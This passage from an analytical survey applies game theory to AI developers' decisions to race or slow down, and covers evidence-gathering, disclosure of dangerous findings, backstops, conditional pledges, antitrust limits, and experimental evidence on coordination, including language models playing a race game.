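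Developers may also study self-acceleration less than would be good for them as a group. If the shared estimate is pessimistic, better private evidence makes success more likely, because developers then give the shared estimate less weight. Each developer ignores this benefit to the others and gathers too little private evidence. If the shared estimate is optimistic, they gather too much. At k = 0.5, the two cases are divided by a shared estimate of 50 percent for r.

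Szkup and Trevino also find that players who want to act alike don't always want to know what others know. They do when k = 0.5. But suppose k is 0.3, private readings start with an error of 10 percentage points, and the shared estimate has an error of 50. If that estimate is between 70 and about 75 percent, a developer can have less reason to improve its own evidence when its rivals are better informed. More precise public evidence can also lead players to acquire either less private evidence or more.

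### Choosing what to learn

Players in that model choose how precise their readings are, but that precision is the same at every level of danger. *Coordination with flexible information acquisition* (Yang, 2015) lets two players choose what to learn as well as how much. Gathering evidence lowers a player's payoff in proportion to how much it reduces the player's uncertainty, so each player gathers only what it needs for its decision. When this loss is small, the game again has several equilibria.

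In the two-developer example, each developer might buy a test that shows only whether θ is above 3. If the test is perfect, a developer with a positive result knows that its rival has one too and will slow, so slowing is best. After a negative result, it knows that its rival will race, so racing is best. The same would be true if the dividing line were anywhere else between 2.5 and 20, such as 15. Each developer wants to use the same line as its rival.

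Less detailed evidence can therefore lead to a better outcome. At θ = 5, two developers with very precise readings of the usual kind both race, but two that know only that θ is above 3 both slow. In an earlier version of this work, *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations* (2012), Yang notes that players with the usual kind of readings could do better if they could commit to discarding some of their information, which would never benefit a single decision-maker.

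The result depends on a perfectly sharp test. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* (Morris and Yang, 2022) shows that the game again has a single equilibrium if players cannot perfectly distinguish almost identical states and gathering information takes few resources. A developer near the dividing line is then unsure what its rival's test has shown, and the step-by-step argument leads back to a threshold of 6. The assumption of an imperfect test suits self-acceleration better, because no realistic test could reliably tell a θ of 2.99 from one of 3.01.

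A developer might also try to find out what its rival knows. In Yang's model, players can learn only about the underlying state, but *Unrestricted information acquisition* (Denti, 2023) lets them learn about each other's information too. If the difficulty of acquiring information is measured as in Yang's model, players almost always choose the risk-dominant action once information is easy to acquire. With some other measures, they only become more likely to choose it. They favor this action because they put the most effort into avoiding the mistake that would lower their payoff more. In the two-developer example, that mistake is slowing alone when θ is below 6 and missing a joint slowdown when θ is above 6.

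Denti (2016) finds that the incentive to learn what others know weakens as players become more numerous and each becomes smaller. The incentive should therefore be strong among a handful of frontier developers, giving them a reason to investigate one another's test results as well as products.

### Measuring and not telling

A developer that has tested must decide whether to reveal the result. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is high, and that a developer with a perfect test publishes reassuring results and hides alarming ones. If outsiders know that it has tested, they can infer from its silence that the danger is high. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that it has tested, its silence raises their estimate only to 33 percent. A developer with an alarming result therefore benefits from keeping the test itself secret. If developers had to disclose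 which tests they had run, perhaps with confirmation from an outside evaluator, outsiders could draw conclusions from a developer's silence even if the results stayed confidential.

A developer may also keep quiet because a warning shows its rivals how far it has progressed. Ding cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders prepare, but competitors also learned from it that such a model existed.

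In Ding's model, the rival believes the warning but may still speed up, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects and a warning therefore suggests that the laboratory publishing it is advanced. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they withhold dangerous findings more often. In a worked example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones. A warning leads the rival to speed up 61 percent of the time.

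Rewarding publication can make an accident more likely. If a subsidy raises the return to publishing from 4 to 7 in the example, the shares that publish rise to 33 and 50 percent. But the rival then always speeds up after a warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in Ding's model, because a laboratory publishes only if the protection is worth more to it than the harm from a faster rival.

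A confidential channel to defenders works better. With the return to publishing still at 4, adding this channel raises the share of laboratories that report to about 31 percent among advanced laboratories and 33 percent among the others. Public warnings then lead the rival to speed up only 8 percent of the time, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large, even though confidential reports protect less than public ones.

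In Ding's model, laboratories receive evidence without deciding whether to look for it. Compulsory publication would stop them from hiding results, but Ding notes that it might also change which evaluations they run.

### Telling selectively

Publishing selected results creates a different problem, because rivals may not believe them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is high, and that a test gives an alarming result 50 percent of the time if the danger is high and 10 percent of the time if it is low. One alarming result should raise the rival's estimate to 56 percent. If the rival suspects that the developer ran ten such tests and would have shown it any alarming result, its estimate should rise only to 28 percent, because ten tests would produce at least one alarming result 65 percent of the time even if the danger were low.

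*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. A developer may do this with good intentions, such as persuading a rival to join a safety project it thinks they both need. But a rival that would lose ground by slowing down has reason to suspect manipulation, and this suspicion also hurts developers that share evidence honestly.

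According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence, because the sender gains little by exaggerating if the rival will soon find out. But a warning gains little time for a rival that is about to make the same discovery. The leader's warning would be most useful to a rival that is far from discovering the danger, which is also the rival least able to check it.

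In the model, laboratories can be caught in a "hysteresis trap", in which their thresholds for action are too high for even convincing warnings to meet. More honest disclosure would not be enough to free them. The trap also weakens the incentive to test, because evidence that falls below a laboratory's threshold is of little use to the laboratory that gathers it.

### When evidence shows who is ahead

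Measuring self-acceleration gives information about both a developer's progress and the danger. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study only information about progress. In their model, two states have randomly drawn capability levels and, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, give up some performance to be safer. They compare races in which each state knows neither state's capability, only its own, or both.

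Suppose capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3, the better performer always wins, and each state considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The paper's formulas then give a risk of disaster of zero if the states know neither capability level, 15 percent if each knows only its own, and 30 percent if both are public. A state that knows neither level can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. Weak states cut corners when each knows only its own capability, and closely matched states do so when both levels are public.

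Public information can be safer than private information if luck also affects who wins. Closely matched states then gain less by cutting corners, and states that know they are far apart compete less. In the paper's main illustration, public information is safer when a performance lead of half a unit wins less than about 95 percent of the time. Knowing nothing is never riskier than knowing only one's own capability.

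Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close contest and led the United States to speed up a delayed satellite programme.

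These results compare races in which both states are informed with races in which neither is, so they don't show that a developer would choose ignorance. If one state could learn its position in secret, the knowledge could only help it. Ignorance would therefore be hard to maintain without an agreement that each side could check.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, each state's technical knowledge grows over time, and all states know who is ahead. In every period, a state can deploy a risky version of the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are bitter rivals, a capable laggard gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. If they are less hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits and the risk is lower than in an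 even race. Revealing a lead could therefore discourage a distant competitor but provoke a hostile one that is only slightly behind.

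## Conditional pledges and backstops

In the running example, both developers would gain from slowing together at any θ above 1, but they slow only when θ exceeds c + s, which equals 6. Two kinds of promise can narrow this gap. A backstop compensates a developer that slows while its rival races, and a conditional commitment obliges a developer to slow only if its rival does too.

### Limiting the loss from slowing alone

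Suppose a government pays b to any developer that slows alone. Slowing then beats racing by qθ − s + b if the rival races, and by the same amount as before if the rival slows. With very precise private evidence, the threshold becomes

θ* = c + s − b

A backstop of 2 lowers the threshold for slowing from 6 to 4. At θ = 5, both developers now slow and lose nothing, instead of racing and losing 4 each. The government pays nothing in this case, because neither developer slows alone. It sometimes has to pay when evidence is noisier. With an error of σ = 1 in the readings, exactly one developer slows about 46 percent of the time at θ = 4, but only about 2 percent of the time at θ = 6.

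The largest useful backstop in the example is 3.5, which lowers the threshold to 2.5. Below that point, a developer gains by racing past a rival that has slowed, and paying the rival doesn't change this. A backstop of 4 cancels the whole cost of slowing alone, so a developer wants to slow at any θ above zero if its rival races. Below 2.5, it still wants to race if its rival slows. One developer then slows and collects the payment while the other races ahead, so the problem becomes free-riding instead of coordination. With this backstop, slowing is a strategic substitute for any θ below about 3.3, although between 2.5 and 3.3 each developer slows whatever the other does.

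Deposit insurance works on the same principle. A depositor who will get the money back even if the bank fails has no reason to join a run, so the insurer may never have to pay. *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) gives depositors private signals of a bank's health and derives a single level of health below which they run. That level depends on how much the bank promises to people who withdraw early. *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) finds that a solvent bank can fail because too few lenders renew their loans, which gives a central bank a reason to lend to it. The counterpart for AI developers is the range from 2.5 to 6, where a joint slowdown would hold if it started but doesn't start.

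Guarantees also affect what people do beforehand, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Government Guarantees and Financial Stability* (Allen, Carletti and colleagues, 2018) adds guarantees to a bank-run model and finds that banks respond in ways that sometimes make runs more likely, though the guarantees still improve welfare. A developer with a backstop might borrow more heavily on the promise of staying ahead. If a backstop of 2 led both developers to raise s from 4 to 6, the threshold would be back at 6. Developers that had fallen behind for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips, might also claim to be slowing for safety. Whoever provides the backstop therefore has to check that the developer chose to slow down, not just that it has lost ground.

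### Which developer to protect

If there is money to protect only one developer, protecting the one with less to lose can do more to lower the threshold at which both slow down. In the earlier example with unequal exposure, A loses 4 by slowing alone, B loses 8, and both switch at about θ = 7.5. A backstop of 2 lowers this common threshold to about 6.9 if it goes to B and to about 5.6 if it goes to A. The backstop for A removes most of what A still stands to lose near the threshold, and B is more willing to slow once it can count on A.

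Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, asked whom to subsidise when many small players differ in what they give up and what they gain. They found that players who benefit little from success have a large effect on whether it happens. Suppose two groups of small developers each control half of the frontier. Developers in one group give up 4 by slowing and gain 10 if the slowdown succeeds, while those in the other give up 2 and gain 5. Developers in both groups need a 40 percent chance of success to join, so a slowdown succeeds if it requires less than 60 percent of the frontier. A subsidy of 1 per developer raises this limit to 65 percent if it goes to the group that gains 10, and to 70 percent if it goes to the group that gains 5.

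The money has a larger effect on the second group because it covers a larger share of what success is worth to them. For AI, this favours subsidising the developers that take the danger least seriously, as long as they control enough of the frontier to matter. Such a policy might be hard to defend in public because companies would receive more money for having been less concerned about the danger.

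### Slowing only if the rival slows

A conditional pledge removes the risk of slowing alone instead of compensating for it. Suppose the developers can sign a binding agreement to slow that takes effect only if both sign, and each can verify that the other complies. If either refuses, both race. The only possible outcomes are that both slow or both race, so the temptation c and the cost s no longer matter. Each developer gets 0 if both slow and 1 − θ if both race. Signing is therefore weakly dominant when θ > 1, meaning that it is never worse than refusing and is better if the rival signs.

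Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its goal. Suppose two neighbours each value a street lamp at $60, and it costs $100. Neither would buy it alone, but each can safely offer $50 if a collector refunds the money when the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) proved in *Provision of Public Goods* that such refunds lead people to fund a public good efficiently, provided they know one another's valuations and don't play certain fragile equilibria.

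Conditional pledges can have a fragile equilibrium in which nobody contributes. A slowdown agreement can fail in the same way, because a developer that expects its rival to refuse gains nothing by signing. In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if too few others did. Similarly, a small payment to a developer that signs alone would make signing the better choice when it expects its rival to refuse, and no payment would be due if both signed.

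Private evidence hinders coordination much less here than in the original game. A developer's signature matters only if its rival also signs, so the developer should estimate θ as if the rival has signed. Because the rival's signature is evidence of danger, a developer whose readings have an error of σ = 1 signs at any reading above about 0.4.

The agreement also helps when a rival is sceptical. If B counts only a tenth of the damage, the developers slow together without an agreement only when θ is above 25, but B will sign an agreement when θ is above 10. However, if the agreement needs every signature, the most sceptical developer can prevent it from taking effect for all the others.

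If the pledge isn't binding, each developer can sign and then race. The temptation to race returns, so no such pledge can hold below θ = 2.5. Above that point, the pledge holds if each developer trusts the other to comply. Without that trust, the loss from slowing alone matters again, and the threshold can be as high as 6.

A fine can replace some of this trust. At θ = 1, cheating on a rival that complies gains 1.2, so a fine of that size, if certain, would remove the temptation wherever joint slowing is worthwhile. If inspectors caught only half of all cheating, the fine would have to be 2.4. A fine paid to the developer left behind moves the threshold twice as far as one paid to the government, because it reduces the temptation to cheat and also acts as a backstop. The table compares the arrangements when private evidence is very precise and cheating is always detected.

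| Arrangement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No promise | 6 |
| Backstop of 2 | 4 |
| Fine of 2 for racing while the rival slows, paid to the government | 4 |
| The same fine, paid to the developer left behind | 2 |
| Binding agreement that takes effect only if both sign | 1 |

### Pausing when any model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for a conditional slowdown. Under this proposal, when a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers are told of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. They resume only after an investigation, once safeguards meet an agreed standard.

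When everyone hears about a failed test, no developer has to guess how its rivals have read their own private evidence. But because a single failure stops everyone, each additional test raises the chance of an unnecessary pause. If three developers each run a test that wrongly signals danger 5 percent of the time, that chance is 14 percent. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and that a developer that is behind might want one to catch up.

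Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to enforce the scheme. In the voluntary version, which is closest to the non-binding pledge, developers face only public pressure. In another, developers sign a contract with penalties, but courts often cannot force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer could break the agreement and pay the penalty. They suggest tying penalties to revenue, which makes sense in the model because the gain from cheating grows with the value of the lead.

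They prefer a third version, in which one auditor tests every developer's models, announces failures and decides when work can resume. This would make selective reporting harder. A developer could still train a model to pass the tests without making it safe, though keeping some test questions secret would make that harder too. In the long run they want a law that requires both the tests and the pause. Under such a law, a developer's own threshold would matter only if the developer could break the law without being caught.

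### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A careful leader that believed this would have less to fear from slowing near the end of the race. If developer A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B will stop competing whatever B's evidence shows, and B knows this, their common threshold falls from 6 to about 5.4.

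The clause has two weaknesses as a backstop. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, so the rival can't count on its help. A rival also triggers the promise by getting close to AGI, not by slowing down, which could give a rival that expected OpenAI's help a reason to speed up.

Anthropic's original pledge to pause didn't depend on what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous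 AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a separate appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

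This argument makes q negative, as in Tan's case of a developer that considers itself more careful than its rival. No evidence could then justify slowing alone, and a backstop would have to grow with the danger. At q = −0.1, a developer would need a payment of 4 to slow alone if there were no damage, but 6 at θ = 20. The argument doesn't apply to a conditional pledge, which never obliges a developer to slow alone, so it is a better reason to make an unconditional promise conditional than to give up promises.

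The change also shows that a voluntary policy does little to bind the company that wrote it. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return for Anthropic's promise would have to consider that Anthropic could rewrite the promise later.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps to slow frontier AI development without halting it (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments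 would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Embedded evaluators make other promises easier to verify and might shorten the detection lag that limits cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but they don't directly change c or s. If evaluators raised the chance of catching a cheat from 50 to 90 percent, the fine needed to deter cheating at θ = 1 would fall from 2.4 to about 1.3.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. The model supports this objection at low levels of danger. When θ is below 2.5, a developer still gains by cheating if evaluators can report it but nobody punishes it. At higher levels, reliable reports could be enough without penalties, since each developer wants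 to slow if it knows the other has.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that would provide some of the missing enforcement. According to the summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed testers could block both a model's release and its training. Developers would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days.

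A voluntary wait leaves c and s in place, but a wait that applies to every frontier developer removes most of both because their relative positions stay roughly the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei called this "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, which suggests that s is considerable even for a short delay, though a chief executive has reasons to make a sacrifice sound large.

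### How antitrust law limits joint pledges

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide by itself to develop its products more slowly, but a court may treat an agreement between competitors to do so as a restriction on output, which Felstead identifies as one of the main antitrust concerns. Developers therefore face legal risk if they make the joint promise that would protect them from s, but not if they make the unilateral promise that exposes them to it. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

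A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Others think courts can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a cartel by judging each agreement on its effects.

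Alaga and Schuett, who say they aren't antitrust experts, suggest that developers might avoid the problem by signing separate agreements with an auditor or industry body. But these agreements could still be unlawful if each developer's commitment depends on its competitors making the same one. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had conspired through the retailer Toys "R" Us, because each had agreed to restrict sales to warehouse clubs on condition that its competitors did the same. Making a conditional offer in public is risky too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, after its chief executive told analysts that it would stop competing for its rival's customers if the rival did likewise. Both cases involved commercial gain, and a court might treat a real safety measure differently, but a developer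 can't be sure that it would.

Legal uncertainty alone can prevent an agreement. Suppose a slowdown pact exposes each developer to an expected legal cost of 3. Joint slowing is then worth −3 instead of 0, and signing makes sense only when θ is above 4, rather than above 1. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a suit already accuses four companies of agreeing to slow down.

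Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Such a letter would lower the expected cost without changing the law, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Shared testing and incident reports are probably easier to defend than a joint slowdown because they don't directly limit what anyone produces.

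Competitors may also lobby together for a law that restrains them all. US courts generally protect such lobbying even when the law would reduce competition, so developers can ask Congress for a slowdown that they might not be allowed to arrange among themselves. The government would then have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to justify a slowdown, and developers hold most of that evidence.

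## Experiments and field estimates of coordination under noisy evidence

The thresholds in the AI example assume that developers respond to evidence, and to each other, as the theory predicts. With precise private evidence, two developers should race at readings below 6 and slow down above 6, even though a joint slowdown would hold from 2.5 upwards. Economists have tested such predictions on students playing for money and, in 2026, on seventy years of coup attempts. People tend to follow thresholds, but often lower ones than the theory predicts. In two experiments, noisier evidence also made participants more cautious, where the theory predicted it would make them bolder.

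### Students choosing between a safe and a risky action

The standard test is *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15. Each student chose between a safe action, which paid a fixed amount, and a risky one, which paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. A higher Y also reduced the number of players needed. If the game is applied to AI developers, the risky action is slowing down and a higher Y represents a stronger case for slowing down.

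In about half of the sessions, every student saw Y. In the others, each student saw only a private reading within 10 points of Y. Each student made 160 choices, learned the results after every ten choices, and earned roughly €14 to €22.

In about 92 percent of cases, a student's ten choices in a round were consistent with a threshold rule, with the safe action chosen below some value and the risky one above it. The table compares the predicted thresholds with the average values of Y above which the risky action succeeded. If players could agree on the outcome best for all of them, the threshold would equal the safe payoff.

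| Safe payoff | Players needed when Y equals the safe payoff | Predicted, private readings | Observed, private readings | Observed, Y public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The thresholds changed with the payoffs as the theory predicts, but they often differed from the predicted values. When the safe payoff was 20, the thresholds of students with private readings were close to the prediction. When it was 50, their thresholds were only 25 to 30 percent of the way from the safe payoff to the predicted value. In the last row, where Y was public, groups succeeded when Y was about 53 or higher. At 53, a student who took the risky action could gain 3 or lose 50, which makes sense only for someone about 95 percent sure of success.

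Students were boldest when the fewest others had to join, although the first and third rows rest on only two sessions for each kind of information. If AI developers deviated from the prediction by the same proportions, their threshold could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 6.4. The lower end would be more likely if a slowdown needed only some frontier developers to join.

Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that making Y public brings back both equilibria or makes behaviour harder to predict, although theory predicts both effects. Public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points on average and usually produced a cleaner dividing line between failure and success within a session. The line varied between groups. When the safe payoff was 20 and all 15 players were needed at that value, it ranged from 33 to 48 with public information and from 38 to 50 with private readings. An observer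 who had watched a group for a while could predict its choices quite well, but a new group would be harder to predict. The same difficulty applies to the one group of frontier AI developers, because nobody has watched it attempt a slowdown.

Practice also helped the students. In a typical group of 15 newcomers, about 11 followed a sensible threshold in the first round, and nearly 13 did in the second, after seeing some results. But developers might get only one attempt. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) studied coordination games that people play only once and found that the players' combined behaviour was still fairly predictable, although no Nash equilibrium described it.

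### Risk dominance or simple caution?

Another experiment, by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, seems to support the theory more strongly. It tested Carlsson and van Damme's approach by comparing common and private information. Heinemann and colleagues report that players in both conditions converged to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which the theory predicts for private information.

But in that game, the risk-dominant action was also the maximin action, the one with the better worst case, so the players may just have been playing safe. For AI developers, the two rules give very different answers. In the two-developer example, slowing has a better worst case than racing only when θ is above 20, so developers that followed maximin would keep racing long after θ passed 6.

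Heinemann and colleagues' own experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. Maximin players would have waited until Y reached 73 or more, and no group came close. Ordinary caution therefore seems unlikely to raise the threshold to the point where slowing alone is worthwhile, at least when a failed attempt costs a student less than a euro.

### Better evidence makes people bolder

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied the quality of private evidence. Two players each choose whether to take a risky action that costs T. It pays θ if both take it, or if θ is so high that one player is enough. Staying out pays nothing. With very precise signals, a player at the threshold for acting should think the other has a 50 percent chance of joining, so the threshold should be 2T. Different participants received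 signals of θ with a noise standard deviation of 0, 1, 10 or 20.

Most participants used thresholds, but more precise signals moved those thresholds in the opposite direction from the prediction. With very precise signals, participants took the risky action almost whenever they would gain by taking it together, instead of waiting for 2T. They were more cautious when signals were poor.

To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked participants what they believed. Participants' estimates of θ were accurate on average, especially when signals were precise. But they overestimated the chance that the other player would join when signals were precise and underestimated it when signals were noisy. They seem to have treated uncertainty about θ as uncertainty about what the other player would do.

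Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021) found the same reversal in a regime-change game. With the payoffs they chose, noisier private information should have produced more attacks, but it made participants more cautious. They explain this with level-k thinking, in which each player reasons only a limited number of steps about what others will do. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond three levels. In the AI example, three levels are too few to determine what to do for most readings between 2.5 and 20.

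This disagreement with the theory matters more for AI than the exact level of the threshold. In the theory, private noise with a standard deviation of 3 lowers the developers' threshold from 6 to about 5, so better tests would raise the threshold and slightly delay a slowdown. If developers behave like these participants, better tests would make a slowdown happen sooner.

The number of players also favours this more hopeful reading. In older experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, pairs reached the best outcome even under unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after coordinating successfully in other versions of the game. A handful of developers is closer in size to a pair. But in Szkup and Trevino's game, a player who stays out gains nothing when the other goes in alone, whereas a developer that keeps racing gains ground on a rival that has slowed. Developers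 also employ people who can work through the theory. If those people reason further than students do, developers may end up closer to the predicted threshold and slow later.

### Visible steps before the decision

In the experiments above, players choose at the same moment. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025), they could first make a visible investment. More than 600 people played in pairs over several rounds. In each round, both could pay to raise the value of a joint task for the rest of the game. After seeing each other's investments, they chose between the joint task, which paid off only if both picked it, and a safe individual one.

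Most pairs coordinated on the joint task, but they invested too little because each investor ignored the benefit to the other player. Only 43 percent of pairs achieved the best possible result. Some evidence suggested that players also used investment to show they intended to choose the joint task. The closest equivalent for AI developers would be spending on safety work or monitoring that is useful only if others slow down too. Such spending could make a promise to slow down more believable, although the players in this experiment knew all the payoffs and had no noisy evidence to interpret.

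### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played companies in a two-player race. In each round, Safe development moved a player one step, while Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might lose everything it had earned. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

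If players could only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, the game would have two equilibria, like a stag hunt, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. The risk-dominance test compares the two strategies against a rival equally likely to play either. Always choosing Safe is worth about 32 units, while always choosing Unsafe is worth about 38 at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 9.5 at 90 percent. The strategies are worth the same at a maximum risk of about 66 percent, so by this test players should mostly choose Unsafe at 60 percent and Safe at 90 percent.

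From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that behaviour would differ between the two higher risks, but they found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played.

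Players who can change course each round have better options than always playing Safe. Choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats an always-Safe rival by half a step, at little risk. But even when the researchers added strategies that copy the rival's last move, the only equilibrium at 90 percent was to start with Safe and then copy, so two such players choose Safe throughout.

The response may have been weak because each participant saw only one level of risk. The students in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment saw Y change 160 times and could easily learn to treat high and low values differently. Developers are somewhere in between, since their evidence changes over time but they see only one history. The weak response gives some reason to doubt that stronger evidence of danger alone would produce the sharp switch that the theory predicts.

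Participants responded much more to their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that developers' slowdowns are strategic complements, though the researchers caution that the association may not be causal.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly negative. The first result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for how each player had opened the game, and the researchers looked for it after their planned comparisons had failed.

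The game also leaves out private evidence and shared harm, which are central to the theory. Everyone knew the maximum risk exactly, and a setback hurt only the winner, so a participant's only reason to fear a reckless rival was that the rival might win. The experiment can therefore show how people react to a competitor's visible speed, but not how they would respond to private evidence of a shared disaster.

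### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

People also varied more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the runs by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Every run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that they sorted fell into one of two patterns. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but about half of its runs fitted none of the eleven patterns.

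Claude Opus 5 behaved more like the theoretical player than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when the risk was high. An evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread, similarly predicts Unsafe play 99 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent and 2 percent at 90 percent.

It would still be a mistake to use such models as stand-ins for AI developers in a simulated race, because the results would depend heavily on which model the researchers chose and how they described its role. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model may also make plausible choices without correctly working out the game's payoffs. In a separate check, a smaller model,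 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

### Estimating a global game from coups

Field data can show how people coordinate when the stakes are much higher. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) fitted a global game to coup attempts in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. Of the 10,764 country-years, 839 had at least one attempt, and 376 of those had a successful one. In the model, an attempt occurs whenever overthrowing the regime would benefit the participants. The potential participants then play a regime-change game, each with a noisy private signal of the regime's strength.

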